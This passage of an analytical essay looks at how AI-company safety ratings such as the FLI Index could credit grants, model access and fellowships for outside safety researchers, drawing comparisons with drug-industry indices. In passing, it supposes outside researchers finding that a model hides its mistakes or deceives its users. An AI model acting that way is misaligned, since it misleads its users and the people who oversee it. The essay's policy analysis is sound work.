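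A fee paid to an outside evaluator doesn't count as in-house research, because the evaluator does the work, and it isn't a gift, because the company is buying a test of its own product. With an unpaid evaluator such as METR, the company may provide valuable access but spend almost nothing, so its spending can understate its support.

The OECD writes in the manual's foreword that advising on policy targets is beyond its scope. A rater can use the rule to decide where to record a grant, but not how much credit the grant deserves.

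### Two companies with $100 million each

The method matters a lot when comparing two hypothetical companies. Company A spends $100 million on its own safety research and gives nothing away, while Company B spends $80 million on its own research and gives $20 million to outside researchers.

| What the rater counts | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the company provides | $100 million | $100 million | Tie |
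| Research the company performs | $100 million | $80 million | A |
| In-house research and outside help as separate indicators | $100 million and $0 | $80 million and $20 million | Depends on the weights |

To see how the weights matter, suppose the rater scores each indicator from 0 to 4. Company A gets 4.0 for in-house research, and B gets 3.2 because it spends 80% as much. A gets 0 for outside help, and B gets some score *g*. If outside help has a share *w* of the combined weight, the totals are:

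A = 4(1 − *w*)

B = 3.2(1 − *w*) + *gw*

B leads when *gw* is greater than 0.8(1 − *w*). If B gets full marks for outside help, it leads when that indicator has more than one sixth of the weight. With equal weights, which the FLI Index nominally uses, B needs only a score above 0.8, so a D (1.0) for its $20 million would be enough.

Someone who wants to know how much money a company adds to safety research should count what it provides. Performance is a better guide to how much safety work the company can do on its own models. Separate indicators also show whether the company shares its resources, but the result depends on the chosen weights.

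All three methods treat a dollar spent inside the company as equal to a dollar spent outside it, but the two may not buy the same amount of research. If a company researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, and an academic costs $200,000, B's $20 million would pay for 20 people inside the company or 100 outside it. The 100 might still achieve less on a problem that requires the company's unreleased models.

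### What access is worth

Access is even harder to add to a budget than grants are, because it has no single value. Its list price (if it has one), the company's cost of providing it, and its value to the researcher can differ widely.

API credits with a list price of $1,000 might cost the company $300 for the computing the researcher uses, plus any sale it loses because the researcher would otherwise have paid. To the researcher, the credits are worth at most $1,000 in cash, because that cash would buy the same credits or something more useful. They may be worth much less, and they are worth nothing to someone who needs to see a model's activations.

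That upper limit doesn't apply when a company shares something it doesn't sell, such as an unreleased model or a version without safety training, because there is no list price. Sharing it may take a few days of staff time, plus security precautions and some risk of a leak. It could be worth more than a large grant to a researcher who can't do the experiment any other way, but it would be useless to most others.

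A survey of research spending would largely miss this kind of help, because a researcher who gets free access has no spending on it to report. If raters used list prices, they would overvalue credits and give special access no value. Using the company's costs would reward inefficiency, since a company that spent six months negotiating each agreement would look more generous than one with a quick, standard process.

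The best measure of outside support's benefit is how much researchers value it, which a rater could estimate with a survey. For example, the rater could ask researchers to choose between a month's access to a helpful-only model and a cash grant, and raise the grant until they preferred it. The estimates would be rough, and researchers who hoped to influence a company might exaggerate. But the answers would at least show whether researchers wanted what the company was offering.

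The company's cost still matters if a rater wants to know how much the company gave up. Publishing a model's weights may reduce a company's sales, and it creates risks for other people that don't appear in the company's accounts. Before assigning a value to access, a rater therefore needs to decide whether to reward what the company gave up or how useful the access is.

### Reasons to give credit, and reasons not to

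One reason to credit outside help is that outsiders can check a company's claims without a salary or shares that depend on the answer. But much of the research that companies support doesn't check their claims, and companies choose many of the people they help. The argument is therefore strongest when researchers can choose the question and publish unwelcome results.

Outside help also brings in people whom companies can't or shouldn't hire. A specialist in complexity theory may have a useful idea about AI safety but not want to leave a university. AI companies pay well enough to tempt many such people, but a professor who leaves for a company stops training students and will usually work on the company's own plans.

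Other developers can use the results too. This is less of an argument for outside help in particular, because the Future of Life Institute makes the same point about research that companies publish themselves. But a company can quietly shelve a study by its own staff, whereas a university team with a grant normally wants to publish.

Critics can reply that such support is cheap publicity. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project equaled only a few hours of its revenue, yet it earned an entry in the Index. The company's motive makes no difference to the researchers who get the money, so a rater needn't judge it. The better response is to base the credit on the amount paid, so that a small gift earns little.

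Recruitment is another objection, since more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work there. Many of them presumably still do safety research, so the field still benefits from their work. But the company benefits too, and the rater could count those fellows as part of its in-house effort. The fellows who went elsewhere are a better measure of its help to outsiders.

Companies also influence the topics that outsiders study, which is a good reason to give less credit for a fellowship than for a grant to an independent fund. But companies control the topics of in-house research even more directly, so their influence over outsiders is a poor reason to prefer in-house work.

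The most difficult objection is that a company has no duty to act on what outsiders find. A funded team could show that a model hides its mistakes, and the company could release the next model without fixing the problem. Companies usually have no duty to act on their own staff's findings either, but staff can more easily get something changed because they know which decisions are coming up and can work on the fix themselves. A rater could partly address this by giving more credit to a company that publishes a response when research it supported finds a serious problem in its models.

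### How a ranking of drug companies treats partners

Drug companies develop many of their products with partners, so people who rate them have had to decide how to treat shared research. The Access to Medicine Index ranks 20 large companies on how well they help people in low- and middle-income countries get the companies' products. The tenth edition came out on 10 November 2026 (Access to Medicine Foundation, *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what's possible on access to medicine*). Novartis came first with 3.86 out of 5 and AbbVie last with 1.29 (Access to Medicine Foundation, *Index ranking*).

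The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* gives research and development 30% of the total score. When raters assess whether a company is developing products that poorer countries need, they count its own projects and its collaborations together. The index treats help for others separately. Another indicator rewards companies for publicly disclosing what they spend on either in-house or collaborative research. The FLI Index doesn't reward this kind of disclosure for safety research.

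A separate indicator covers helping universities and public research organisations in those countries build up their own research. This is the closest equivalent to support for outside safety research. The foundation expects the help to go beyond the company's own interests or products. The indicator is one of six in its area, so it would make up 5% of the total if all six counted equally, close to the nominal share of outside help in the FLI Index.

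The foundation has much stricter conditions, however. An initiative counts only if it is active, takes place in a covered country, meets a local need and has a local university or public research institution as a partner. Raters then check whether it has:

- good governance
- goals that fit those of the partner institution
- measured outcomes
- a long-term aim.

They assess at most five initiatives in each area, so a company can't raise its score by listing dozens of small ones. The Alignment Project would probably do well on governance by these standards. A scheme that hands out $1,000 in credits and never reports what researchers did with them would fail on outcomes. One weakness is that the foundation's standards for research don't list safeguards against conflicts of interest, which it does require when a company helps a health system.

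The foundation also checks whether scores on different indicators rise and fall together, which helps it find measures that duplicate each other. A similar check could help the FLI Index, because the same three companies lead on both publications and outside help, though the result wouldn't be conclusive with only nine companies.

Raters can also verify some of what companies claim about partners. For its 2021 edition, the Access to Medicine Foundation compared partnership information with public sources, often published by the partners. A rater of AI labs could easily do the same for any grant with a named recipient.

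Combining in-house and shared work in one score can give a company credit for what its partner did. In the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark 2026* (2026), which rates companies that make drugs for resistant infections, Innoviva scored 80% for a single product, a gonorrhoea treatment. Its partner, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, funded the final-stage trial and developed the plan for getting the drug to patients. Innoviva reported no active programme of its own for discovering new drugs.

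The same project can also count for two companies. BioVersys gets credit for a tuberculosis drug it is developing with GSK. The benchmark also rates GSK and includes collaborations, so GSK could get credit for the same drug. This does little harm in a rating of whether companies are working on the right medicines, but it would be double counting in a measure of safety spending.

### Large and small companies

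A $5 million grant is a bigger commitment for a small company than for a large one, but it funds the same amount of research. Suppose company C spends $10 million on its own safety research and gives $5 million to outside research, while company B spends $80 million and gives $20 million. B gives four times as much as C, but C gives 33% of its total safety spending and B gives 20%.

The Future of Life Institute holds companies of every size to the same absolute standards. That makes sense for most of the Index, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. It is less obviously right for outside help, where a fixed standard favours the richest companies.

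Statisticians and other raters often measure both total effort and effort relative to size. The OECD compares countries by their total research spending and by its share of the economy. The Access to Medicine Foundation's antimicrobial benchmark scores large and small companies on separate scales. A large company needs at least 15 projects against the most important resistant microbes for full marks in that category, and a small one needs five. The benchmark also scores large companies by the number of innovative drugs they are developing, and small ones by the proportion of their drugs that are innovative.

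These adjustments can show effort that an absolute count would miss. The Access to Medicine Foundation found that six of the eight small companies it assessed had innovative medicines in development, and that they were doing more relative to their resources than the large ones. But proportions can overstate the effort of a company with very little to count. F2G's proportion of innovative projects is 100% because its only project qualifies.

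A relative measure of outside help would have a worse problem, because a company could improve its score by cutting its own safety team. If B reduced its in-house spending from $80 million to $40 million and kept giving $20 million, outside help would rise from 20% to 33% of its safety spending, the same share as C's. Revenue would be a better basis for comparison, since it is easier to find than a safety budget and a company is unlikely to cut its sales to improve its score. A young company with large investments and few customers would still look more generous than it was, so a rater would do best to publish both the amount and the share of revenue.

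### Can outside help make up for weak work inside?

Some safety work has to happen inside the company. Outside researchers can discover that a model deceives its users, but they can't retrain it, watch how employees use it or delay its release. A company that gave $100 million to universities and had nobody to do these jobs would still be dangerous.

An average can hide such a gap. If FLI reviewers weighted the four Existential Safety indicators equally, a company with top marks for outside help and zero for strategy, monitoring and published research would average 1.0, which is a D. Google DeepMind got the same grade in that domain in July 2026. This outcome is unlikely in practice because reviewers can use their discretion to keep one high score from making up for the others.

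A rater who prefers a formula could cap the credit for outside help at the company's score for its own safety work. A company that scores 0 for in-house work would then get no credit for its grants, and one that scores 2.0 could earn up to 2.0 for helping outsiders. The cap would not affect company B's lead over A, because B's in-house score of 3.2 is high enough for its outside help to count.

The cap would be harsh on DeepSeek, which has no listed safety publications but lets anyone download its models. Researchers can use the models whether or not DeepSeek does any safety work. A rater could report this help separately, which would show researchers what DeepSeek offers without raising its safety grade.
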